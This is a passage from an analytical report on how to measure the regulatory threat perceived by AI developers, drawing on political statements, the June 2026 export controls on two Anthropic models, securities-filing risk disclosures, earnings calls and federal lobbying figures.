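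In an invented example, a developer sees a 20% chance that a committee will approve a bill. A legislator with no role in the matter warns that AI is dangerous. If the developer would hear such a warning 90% of the time when approval is coming and 80% of the time when it is not, its estimate rises only to 22%. If the committee's chair instead names the bill and a date for the vote, and chairs do this 60% of the time when approval is coming and 10% of the time when it is not, the estimate rises from 20% to 60%.

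The chair's statement is more informative because the chair can schedule the vote and will look weak if the date passes without one. Other statements are informative because the speaker loses allies or donors by making them. In the NOTUS data, fewer than 15% of Republicans were critical of AI, so a company usually learns more from a Republican's criticism than from the same criticism by a Democrat. The exception is a Republican such as Senator Josh Hawley, who has criticised AI so often that a company learns little from one more speech.

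A specific proposal poses little threat if the legislator behind it can't get it passed. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The proposal was very clear, but Sanders doesn't belong to the party that controls the Senate's schedule. A week later, news emerged that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were discussing an AI safety bill. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that they might introduce it within days. Developers had much more reason to worry about this bill, although the news came from anonymous sources, who would face no consequences for being wrong and may have wanted to build momentum.

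Statements by powerful people can also be vague. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced that he would develop AI legislation and hold "insight forums" starting that September (Ambrose, 2023). Few people were better placed to get a bill passed, but he set no date for a law. The Senate AI Working Group followed with a policy roadmap that listed areas of consensus for the Senate to consider. A developer that took the June announcement as a sign of imminent legislation would have overestimated the threat, though perhaps not unreasonably.

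Weighting statements by the speaker's power will usually make the threat look smaller. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely to present AI as an opportunity and that opposition parties leaned more toward regulation. The politicians who most want rules therefore tend to lack the power to pass them. Because an election can change that, a researcher should code each speaker's power on the day of the statement.

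Statements about a particular bill and hearings on it belong in the estimate of that bill's chance of passage, not in a separate term.

### President Trump's statements in autumn 2026

A president can veto bills and direct agencies, so a coder would give President Trump the highest score for power. His statements on AI changed direction several times between September and November 2026.

On September 14 Trump posted repeatedly on Truth Social that the danger of AI destroying the world was a hoax. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) notes that he compared it to warnings about climate change. He also presented himself as a sufficient guardrail and attributed efforts to limit AI to a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He gave up little by posting this, but signing a safety law soon afterwards would have been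 somewhat embarrassing. A developer could therefore have lowered its estimate of the threat from the bill that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating, but it had no reason to do the same for state laws, which don't need the president's signature.

On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the *Washington Examiner* reported. A task force is a stronger signal than a post because officials have to staff it and someone is accountable for it. It was less clear whether the force would restrain developers or help them. Because an intelligence chief led it, a developer could have thought action on national security grounds was more likely without changing its view of Congress.

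In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. This was more informative than another "hoax" post would have been, because it departed from his earlier statements. But he named no guardrail, and opponents of almost any bill can argue that it would help China. A developer might have raised its estimate of the likelihood of a mild federal law without changing its estimate for a strict one.

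On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The two November statements are compatible if he would accept light rules but reject heavy ones. Given his audience, he may have been thinking of international rules, in which case the remark is weaker evidence of his views on American law.

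In June the government had forced one developer to withdraw two models, which gave developers more important evidence about the threat of regulation than the four statements did. If coded only for direction, the statements might score −1, 0, +1 and −1, and their average of −0.25 would suggest a government mildly opposed to regulation.

### The export controls of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and the White House began preparing an executive order in response. The White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May and then abruptly postponed it, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The draft would have given the government access to new models up to 90 days before developers released them to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed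 on June 2 allowed 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The likely burden on developers thus changed considerably within weeks, which a count of bills would not have shown.

The signed text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is easy to code as deregulatory. It opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", calls the access framework voluntary, and states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. A commentary on the legal site Just Security argued that the government couldn't lawfully have required licences without authority from Congress, and that courts would immediately block an attempt. A developer that read both in the first week of June could reasonably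 have put the chance of a forced withdrawal near zero.

On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order was a confidential "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it would have to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

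The legal basis for the controls was doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but restricted all foreign nationals. Commerce also had to treat using a model as exporting it, although customers only send questions and receive answers, and never obtain the weights, the numbers that make the model work. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that Commerce had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. On June 30, after a review, Commerce lifted the controls, which had lasted 18 days (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Weak legal authority may eventually protect a developer, but Anthropic's customers lost access at once.

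Other developers had to work out whether the same thing could happen to them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the action apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that it was not based on any formal test or threshold. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had been trying to designate a "supply chain risk". Anthropic's rivals had less to fear if the order was motivated by hostility to the company than if it was motivated by the models' abilities.

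OpenAI's behaviour suggests that it took the possibility seriously. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. The government approved a broad release in July. The timing makes the order against Anthropic a plausible influence, but OpenAI might have agreed to the delay anyway, to stay on good terms with a government that buys its services.

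Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. He makes the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works. He argues that no single step created a licensing regime, but that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public may use it. After what happened to Anthropic, a request from the government carries an implied threat.

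Conner is a critic of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, also described the order as involuntary preapproval in *What Should Be Done* (2026). However, the order itself disclaims licensing, and OpenAI did agree to its delay. The disagreement is about what would happen to a developer that refused a request. Developers perceived a threat if they thought they might be punished for refusing, whether or not they would have been.

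The framework remains hard to assess because the government reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner still listed which models it covers as an open question. Researchers cannot estimate what the framework will cost developers, though developers who have seen the text can.

There is also some direct evidence that companies had misjudged the government. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described an industry that had bet heavily on a hands-off president and was now reeling. Some in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation. A trade publication's summary of an industry's mood can't show what any one developer believed. But it suggests that in the spring of 2026 companies perceived less of a threat than they faced, probably because they had believed what the government said.

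### Adding executive powers

Coded statements would have missed the events of June, just as bill counts would. The order of June 2 would have scored as a specific promise not to license models, from the most powerful speaker available, ten days before the Commerce Department acted. A measure of the threat therefore needs a term for what the executive branch can do under existing law:

threat = threat from bills + sum over executive powers (chance of use × cost)

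The powers include export controls, designations that keep a company out of government contracts, and executive orders. In the earlier example, state bills posed a threat of $110 million. Suppose a forced withdrawal would cost a developer $1 billion, and that before June 12 it saw a 2% chance of one in the coming year. The total threat was then $130 million. If the order against Anthropic raised that chance to 15%, the total doubled to $260 million, although the bills hadn't changed. Federal preemption would reduce the threat from state bills but not the $150 million threat from the executive branch.

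The chance that the government will use export controls is difficult to estimate, because an export-control letter, unlike a bill, has no public stages, and one episode is too few to calculate a rate. The estimate should stay above the earlier 2% even after Commerce lifted the controls, because developers had learned that the government was willing to use them.

Executive action also changes which safeguards a researcher should look for and when to look for them. Developers had months to influence legislators over SB 1047. The June letter took effect immediately, so a company that wanted to prevent such a letter would have to act without warning, perhaps by sharing models with officials early or fixing jailbreaks faster.

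A list of executive actions compiled from agency notices, court filings and company announcements would be incomplete. In Álvarez Ugarte's terms, the Commerce letter was formal pressure applied in private. The public learned of it because Anthropic had to switch off two widely used models. If a company receives a similar letter about a model it hasn't released, it may change its plans without anyone outside knowing why.

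## Regulation warnings in securities filings

In October 2026 Anthropic described the Commerce Department's June order in its S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public. American securities law requires companies to describe what could go wrong for them, and they often list new regulation. A filing shows what the company itself wrote on a known date, whereas a politician's speech shows at most what the company heard. But lawyers draft these warnings and have their own reasons for including them.

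### What a company has to disclose

Every listed company in the United States files an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Item 1A of the 10-K must describe the most significant risks to the company or its shares, known as risk factors. An S-1 contains a similar section. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) explains that false or incomplete filings can lead to SEC enforcement, shareholder lawsuits or criminal charges.

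The legal test for whether an uncertain event is important to investors resembles the definition of a perceived threat. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this importance depends on both the event's probability and its size. If companies applied this test strictly, a warning about a bill would show that the bill's chance of passing, multiplied by its cost, had crossed some threshold.

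In practice the threshold is very low, because a warning costs almost nothing and nobody sues a company for warning about a law that never comes, while an omission can be expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paragraph on AI laws costs $20,000 in lawyers' time, and that if a costly law passed without the company having warned of it, shareholders would sue and the case would cost $50 million. The paragraph is then worth including whenever the law's chance of passing is above 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. Listed companies have another reason to include it, because a 1995 statute protects many of their forecasts from lawsuits if meaningful warnings accompany them.

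A missing warning is therefore more informative than a warning. Suppose that 98% of companies that see a serious threat include a warning, that 70% of other companies do too, and that an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a particular company sees a serious threat. By Bayes' rule, a warning raises the observer's estimate only to 37.5%, while its absence lowers the estimate to about 3%.

### How many companies warn about AI

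Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected the 10-Ks for reporting years 2020 to 2024, more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies. They searched the text for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "chatbot" and "deepfake", which gave over 110,000 matches in 50,700 different sentences. They read a random sample of 385 matches and found two unrelated to AI. From this they estimate, with 95% confidence, that at least 98.78% of the matches are about AI. They didn't measure how many AI passages the search missed, so the true number of companies discussing AI may be slightly higher.

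In 2020, 4% of companies mentioned AI among their risk factors. By 2024 the share was 43%, about seven times the share in 2022. For the largest companies, *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025) cites the Conference Board, a business research group, which found that 72% of the S&P 500 disclosed AI as a material risk in 2025. The two sources label years differently. Most reports for 2024 reached the SEC in early 2025, so the 43% and the 72% largely describe the same round of filings.

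| Reporting year (most filings early the next year) | All companies, AI anywhere in the 10-K | All companies, AI as a risk | S&P 500, AI as a risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 13% | 4% | – |
| 2022 | 19% | about 6% | 12% |
| 2023 | 35% | – | 58% |
| 2024 | 51% | 43% | 72% |

Neither series measures the regulatory threat that AI developers perceived, because most of the companies don't develop AI and many barely use it. In the 2024 reports, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. Companies that did this for the first time included Sealed Air, which makes packaging, and New Era Helium, neither of which had any reason to fear a law on frontier models.

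Many of the warnings are also not about regulation. In the Conference Board's data, only 41 companies listed "evolving regulation and uncertainty" as a risk, about 8% of the S&P 500 and 11% of the roughly 360 companies that disclosed any AI risk. Using the 72% figure as the share of companies worried about regulation would overstate that share almost ninefold. Some of the 41 were referring to the European Union's AI Act, so even that count is too high for a study of American rules.

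The Maastricht researchers found that legal risk was the most common kind of AI risk. They sampled 50 companies: 20 at random, the ten largest technology companies, and 20 that had just begun to list AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. Two of the researchers independently labelled 444 sentences as legal, competitive, reputational or societal, with more than one label allowed. They agreed on the legal label 90% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, which is good for text of this kind. Kappa was 0.82 for societal risks and 0.75 for reputational ones, but only 0.60 for competitive ones.

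The ten technology companies averaged 17 sentences per filing on legal risk, 11 on competition, eight on societal risks and two on reputation. The random group averaged eight on legal risk. The study's figure for the third group is nine. That is hard to reconcile with the sample, which contained only about 109 sentences from the group's 20 companies, or between five and six each.

However, legal risk covers lawsuits, liability and intellectual property as well as regulation, so a developer facing several copyright suits could fill a page with legal warnings while expecting no new law. The shared dataset has separate sub-labels for compliance costs and legal uncertainty. Someone studying regulation could start from those two and discard the rest.

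How a study defines its categories can change the result. The Conference Board found that reputation was the most common worry, disclosed by 38% of the S&P 500, whereas it took up the fewest sentences in the Maastricht sample. The Board classed privacy problems, false outputs, bias and competitive threats as reputational risks. It also counted the companies that disclosed a risk rather than the sentences about it, as the Maastricht study did.

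The researchers found no disclosures about dangerous AI capabilities, the main subject of SB 1047, even though the sample included Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The companies may have covered safety bills in general language about new laws. The researchers found boilerplate in every group, though they had no systematic way to measure it. Meta, for example, wrote that there could be "no assurance" that using AI would benefit its business, a statement that would apply to almost any technology in any year. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment company, was more informative. It named the EU's AI Act and expected compliance burdens, higher administrative costs and significant penalties.

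### Pressure from the securities regulator

The share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI risk rose from 58% in 2024 to 72% in 2025. In January 2025, as many of them were preparing their annual reports, the Trump administration began rolling back Biden's federal AI safety requirements. The Conference Board attributes the rise to businesses moving from experimenting with AI to using it widely, though state bills and European rules could explain some of it.

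Another likely cause is the SEC. Gary Gensler, its chair until January 2025, repeatedly warned companies against "AI-washing", or exaggerating what they do with AI. In its 2024 review of disclosures, the SEC also asked companies for AI risks specific to them. Earlier research cited by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that companies wrote more about cybersecurity risks after the SEC issued guidance on them. A company could therefore have lengthened its AI warnings in 2025 to satisfy the SEC, without changing its estimate of how likely an AI safety law was.

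A researcher can partly correct for the SEC's pressure to disclose AI risks by measuring the share of a company's AI warnings that concern regulation, instead of the number that do. Suppose a company's AI risk sentences rise from 10 to 30 in a year, and those about new AI laws rise from three to nine. The share stays at 30%, which suggests that the company is writing more about AI risks in general. If the sentences about new laws rise to 15 instead, the share is 50%, and something specific to regulation has probably changed. This method works only if the SEC's pressure affects all AI risks about equally, so it would fail if the SEC had asked for more on regulation in particular.

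### Comparing one year's report with the next

Companies copy most of their risk factors from the previous year's report, so the changes are more informative than the text as a whole. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen found that companies that changed the wording of their reports tended to have lower share returns afterwards, especially when the changes were in the risk factors. Investors had apparently overlooked news in those edits.

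One simple way to measure the change is Jaccard similarity:

similarity = sentences in both reports / different sentences in either report

If last year's passage on AI regulation had 20 sentences, this year's has 24, and 18 appear in both, the similarity is 18 shared sentences out of 26 distinct ones, or 0.69. The researcher then reads the six new sentences and the two that the company dropped. A new sentence that names a bill is better evidence than several that refer to "evolving laws".

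Companies rarely delete warnings from their filings, because doing so saves nothing and could look careless if the risk returned. A count of warnings therefore rises when a threat appears but seldom falls when the threat recedes. For example, a company that had named SB 1047 might warn of "similar legislation" after the veto, and the count would stay the same even though the most serious bill of the year had failed.

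A change from "could" to "has" also helps to date events that affected a company. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Alphabet because the company had allegedly presented a privacy risk as hypothetical after the problem had already occurred. Lawyers have been careful about this distinction since. By the time the wording changes, though, the threat has already become a fact, and a safeguard can no longer prevent it.

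Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are the obvious companies to compare, because they develop advanced models and have filed annual reports for years. Alphabet and Meta file around the start of February. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, just after both had filed, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September, before either filed again. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and it files around the end of July, so its 2024 report came out when the bill had cleared the Assembly's Judiciary Committee and was heading for a floor vote. A difference between Microsoft's warnings and Meta's that year could therefore be due solely to when they filed.

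Quarterly reports narrow the gap, because listed companies must disclose in them any material changes to their risk factors. But a bill that would cost a developer $200 million is small relative to the revenues of Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta, so their lawyers could reasonably leave it out even if the staff responsible for AI models were watching it every week.

### Anthropic's S-1

OpenAI and Anthropic published no securities filings from 2023 to 2025, when they wrote their first safety frameworks and California debated its two main bills. Parekh (2026) notes in his newsletter *AI* that SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public in June 2026, and that OpenAI was expected to list in 2027. On October 26, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed an S-1 to list on Nasdaq.

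Anthropic's S-1 is 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told the broadcaster that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls such documents mostly repetitive boilerplate with some parts that matter. He also thinks Anthropic played down the dangers of AI to sound like a normal company. The filing may therefore mention too many risks while describing the serious ones too mildly, because Anthropic has to use the same document to protect itself from lawsuits and to sell its shares.

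Some of the warnings describe events that had already happened. Anthropic reports that in February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and that in June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of them. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the company warns that similar restrictions could return, last longer or spread to other models. This is consistent with the perceived chance of a forced withdrawal staying higher after June than before it. But the warning is weak evidence of that, because almost any lawyer would have included it after such an event, and "could" fits a 2% chance as well as a 60% one.

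The filing is more useful for estimating costs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic says its dispute with the Defense Department could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. The company also says the harm to its reputation could be significant however the court case ends. An estimate of what government action costs a developer should therefore include lost sales as well as the expense of complying.

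A second group of warnings concerns Anthropic's politics. The company writes that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, writes that this might involve investigations, selective use of existing rules, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for staff. Anthropic also says it could face enforcement that rivals in a similar position would not. Counting bills would not capture this threat, because a bill applies to every developer that meets its criteria. The company still expects to continue its advocacy, including political contributions.

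Stanciuc also lists the open matters that Anthropic names. They include a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the White House framework for testing models before release, and possible antitrust scrutiny of Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom, and none of these matters depends on a new bill.

In a warning quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), Anthropic says regulators have used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less transparent competitors face. A safeguard that involves publishing test results might therefore increase the regulatory threat to the company that adopts it. Suppose that publishing raises the chance of a $1 billion loss from 30% to 32%. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9, publishing then has an expected cost of $18 million, besides the cost of the work itself. A developer that believed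 this and published anyway must have had another reason, such as winning customers' trust or complying with a law. California's SB 53 already required some of Anthropic's disclosures by October 2026.

Anthropic also warns about rules that it supports. It says that it has argued for oversight of frontier AI, particularly of the use of AI to speed up AI development, and that such rules would also apply to Anthropic and could raise its compliance burden, limit its products and slow its growth. Taken literally, the warning means that Anthropic could lose money from regulation it is asking for. But the firm described earlier, which wants strict standards because its rival would find them harder to meet, would have to give the same warning. An S-1 has to disclose what a rule could cost the company, but not how much more it would cost a competitor.

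Anthropic warns investors in the filing that policymakers may not adopt the approaches it favours. A keyword search would misread this warning, because it uses the vocabulary of regulatory risk to describe the risk that those rules won't come. Lansing notes that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed the weaker SB 53, so a coder would also have to record which rules the company wanted. Even a warning about strict regulation may really be about competition. Zhou describes a passage where Anthropic says that tighter rules in the West could let companies in less regulated places innovate and grow faster.

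### The draft of June 1

Anthropic confidentially submitted a first draft of its S-1 on June 1, 2026. President Trump signed the executive order on access to new models the next day, and the Commerce Department issued its export-control letter on June 12. The June draft should therefore show how Anthropic described its regulatory risks just before the federal government intervened, and the October text should show how it described them four months later.

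Anthropic must make the draft public at least 15 days before its road show, the series of meetings at which it presents the offering to investors. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the SEC's procedures require this for every confidential draft a company submits.

Even without seeing the draft, we can tell that Anthropic added the passage on the June export restrictions later, because it submitted the draft 11 days before they began. The passage was in the prospectus by October 2, when Reuters reported on a copy it had seen, in a story carried by Business Standard as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But a company has to describe a major event after it happens, so the addition doesn't show that Anthropic's expectations changed. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows*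 (2026) also points out that companies routinely warn that policy changes could affect their business.

Changes in the general warnings would be better evidence. If the June draft mentioned export controls only as a limit on selling to China, and the October text describes them as a way for the government to shut down a model anywhere, that would suggest Anthropic now saw a different kind of threat. It would also be informative if, after June, the company had moved regulation closer to the front of the risk factors or added the warning about disproportionate action. If that warning was already in the draft, the more likely cause is the dispute with the Defense Department, which began in February.

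Securities filings usually grow as more lawyers read them, so a researcher needs to compare growth in the passages on government action with growth in the other risk factors. In a hypothetical filing, the passages on government action grow from 8,000 words to 11,000 (37.5%), and the rest of the risk factors grow from 40,000 words to 44,000 (10%). The difference of 27.5 percentage points is a rough estimate of the additional attention to government action.

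That estimate would still reflect several causes. Between June and October, President Trump called the danger from AI a hoax, a court upheld the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and California passed more AI laws. The SEC also reviews drafts and often asks for more detail. Any intermediate drafts would help separate these causes, because each draft has its own date. The SEC eventually publishes its comments and the company's replies, so a researcher could identify the passages Anthropic changed at the SEC's request.

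### Earnings calls

Listed companies also discuss their results with investors every quarter, in calls that usually include unscripted questions. Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2019) turned transcripts of these calls into a measure of each company's political risk in *Firm-Level Political Risk*. They first compared political texts with non-political ones, such as an accounting textbook, to find two-word phrases that are typical of politics. They then counted how often those phrases appeared within ten words of "risk", "uncertainty" or a synonym:

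score = sum of the weights of political phrases near a risk word / number of two-word phrases in the call

A phrase gets a higher weight if it is more common in the political texts. Dividing by the length of the call keeps long calls from scoring higher just for being long. The scores varied mostly between individual firms, and much less between sectors or with the overall economy. Firms with higher scores invested and hired less, and lobbied and donated more, as one would expect if the measure tracks something managers care about.

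A researcher could replace the political texts with bills, hearing transcripts and executive orders that concern AI developers. This would matter most for companies that face several political problems at once. A general score for Meta would mix AI rules with antitrust cases and children's online safety, so it could rise sharply in a quarter when nothing had happened on AI.

Earnings calls show when concern changed more precisely than annual reports do. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta held calls in late April, late July and late October 2024. The July calls were held while SB 1047 was moving through the Assembly, and the October calls were a month after its veto. If the bill had worried executives or investors, the AI score should have been higher in July than in October.

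It might well have been zero in both. Most firms avoid discussing regulation on these calls, as Chang and colleagues note, and executives have good reason not to draw investors' attention to a bill they hope will fail. Analysts can raise the subject, but their questions show what investors are worried about. A researcher should therefore score the prepared remarks, the questions and the answers separately. An executive who brings up an AI bill unprompted gives better evidence of the company's concern than one who answers a question about it.

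## Lobbying and election spending

Lobbying spending can reveal concern about a bill that a company's executives never mention to investors. Federal law requires companies to disclose this spending every quarter, and because lobbying costs money, it is better evidence of concern than a standard warning in a securities filing. But the totals cover all of a company's federal lobbying, and AI developers lobby about government contracts and electricity as well as safety rules.

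### What a lobbying report contains

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that employ lobbyists file a report about three weeks after each quarter ends. In these reports, such as Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, a company gives a good-faith estimate of its total lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also picks codes for the general issues it lobbied on, such as DEF for defence. Under each code, it lists specific subjects and bills, the chambers of Congress and agencies its lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists' names.

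The lobbying disclosure form has no space for the company's position on a bill, how much it spent on that bill, or when its lobbyists discussed it. Anthropic reported spending a total of $1.97 million on lobbying for the quarter, so we know only that it spent no more than that on any one bill.

Advertising, political donations and most lobbying of state governments are also missing. The form offers three accounting methods, and a company that uses the tax code's definition of lobbying may include some state work and some advertising. Anthropic uses the act's own definition, which covers only federal lobbying. Trade associations file separate reports, which don't show what each member wanted. TechNet, one such association, spent $440,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, a group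 that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

### Spending from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic spent very little on lobbying in 2023. OpenAI spent $260,000 that year, according to *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic spent $210,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft were each spending more than $10 million a year by then, Henshall (2024) reported in *TIME*.

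The table below combines figures from several sources. PowerMap (2026), a site that tracks corporate influence, supplies OpenAI's 2024 total and most of its 2025 total. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives Bloomberg's 2025 totals for Nvidia and the larger companies. The quarterly figures come mostly from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and later Axios articles, including *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Issue One counts more spending for Alphabet and Microsoft than the news outlets do, so each of those companies has a second row. Raw Story reported Issue One's annual figures, and Tech Oversight reported its figures for early 2026.

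| Federal lobbying, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | about 3.0 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 1.2 | – |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | – | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.56 | 1.97 | – |
| Nvidia | – | about 0.7 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.25 | – |
| These three together, POGO | – | – | – | about 4.7 | – | about 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Meta | over 10 | – | 26.3 | 5.8 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
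| Google | over 10 | – | 13.1 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 | – |
| Alphabet, Issue One | – | about 14.8 | 16.6 | – | 4.1 | 5.3 | – |
| Microsoft | over 10 | – | 9.4 | 2.0 | – | 2.7 | – |
| Microsoft, Issue One | – | about 10.3 | 10.1 | – | 2.6 | about 3 | – |

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, published *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* in October 2026. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the second quarter. The three had spent about $37 million since the beginning of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

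A 23% rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the companies' own reports for that quarter add up to only $4.42 million. POGO may have added the reports of outside lobbying firms. Companies must include what they pay those firms in their own totals, so adding the firms' reports would count the fees twice. Legis1, a legislative data service, does this for Anthropic, adding $1.02 million from outside firms' reports to $3.92 million from the company's own.

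*Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, puts the three companies' third-quarter lobbying total at nearly $6 million. They reported about $3.8 million a year earlier, a rise of a little under 57%, close to POGO's 61%. The counting method seems to change the total by about a quarter but makes little difference to the growth rate.

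### A threat or a new office?

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's lobbying spending nearly doubled to $2.22 million and Anthropic's nearly tripled to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in previous years. These figures come from a *Financial Times* report, which the Norwegian site Digi.no summarised in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. A law on frontier models would bind Google as well as OpenAI, so if fear of such a law had been the main cause of the increases, Google's spending should have risen too.

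At least part of the rise at the young companies came from setting up Washington offices. Issue One notes that Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years earlier. According to AI Directory's summary of a *New York Times* report, OpenAI and Anthropic opened offices in Washington and hired lobbyists in 2026. Doing so would raise a company's spending even if it thought new rules were no more likely than the year before. The company might also be following ordinary corporate practice. Issue One's Michael Beckel told Fortune (2026) that companies in every sector want friends in Washington.

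Flat lobbying spending doesn't show that Google was unconcerned. By Issue One's count, Alphabet was paying 111 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, and it could move some of them to an AI bill without spending more. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reported that Google's spending fell slightly at the end of 2025, from $3.6 million to $3.4 million, in a quarter when it lobbied on at least a dozen federal bills on AI and children's online safety. Counts also differ on whether Alphabet's spending was flat in 2026, with Issue One's showing a rise from $4.1 million in the first quarter to $5.3 million in the second.

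Percentages exaggerate the growth in the young companies' lobbying spending. According to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, an increase of $1.2 million. Meta's spending fell by nearly the same dollar amount between the first and second quarters of 2026, a drop of only about 15%.

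Anthropic's lobbying reports contain some evidence of how it spent its money. Anthropic (2026) reported expenses of $1,560,000 for January to March and listed seven registered lobbyists, three of them marked as new. One had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate. Spending rose by 26% in April to June, but the report for that period lists the same seven people. Anthropic may have paid outside firms more, or the new lobbyists may have been on the payroll for only part of the first quarter.

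The June export controls are another possible cause, and Axios describes them as setting off a scramble to negotiate. But the Commerce Department didn't send its letter until June 12, which left only 19 days in the quarter, counting that day. If Anthropic kept spending at its first-quarter rate of about $17,300 a day through June 11, it would have spent $1.25 million by then, leaving $720,000 for the last 19 days, or about $38,000 a day. The quarterly total is equally consistent with Anthropic more than doubling its daily spending after the letter and with a steady rise that began in April.

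The list of agencies is more informative than the total. In the first quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists contacted only Congress and the White House. In the second, they also contacted the Treasury and the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. Even this isn't conclusive, because the form doesn't give contact dates. Anthropic was already lobbying on export controls in the first quarter and might have approached Commerce in April about chip sales to China.

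### Other reasons to lobby

Developers can increase their lobbying spending because they support a rule, not only because they fear regulation. In 2024 OpenAI publicly supported Senate legislation to authorise an AI Safety Institute that would set national standards, according to *AI Lobby Expands*. Higher spending on that bill would have meant that OpenAI wanted it to pass, perhaps because it preferred federal standards to any the states might write.

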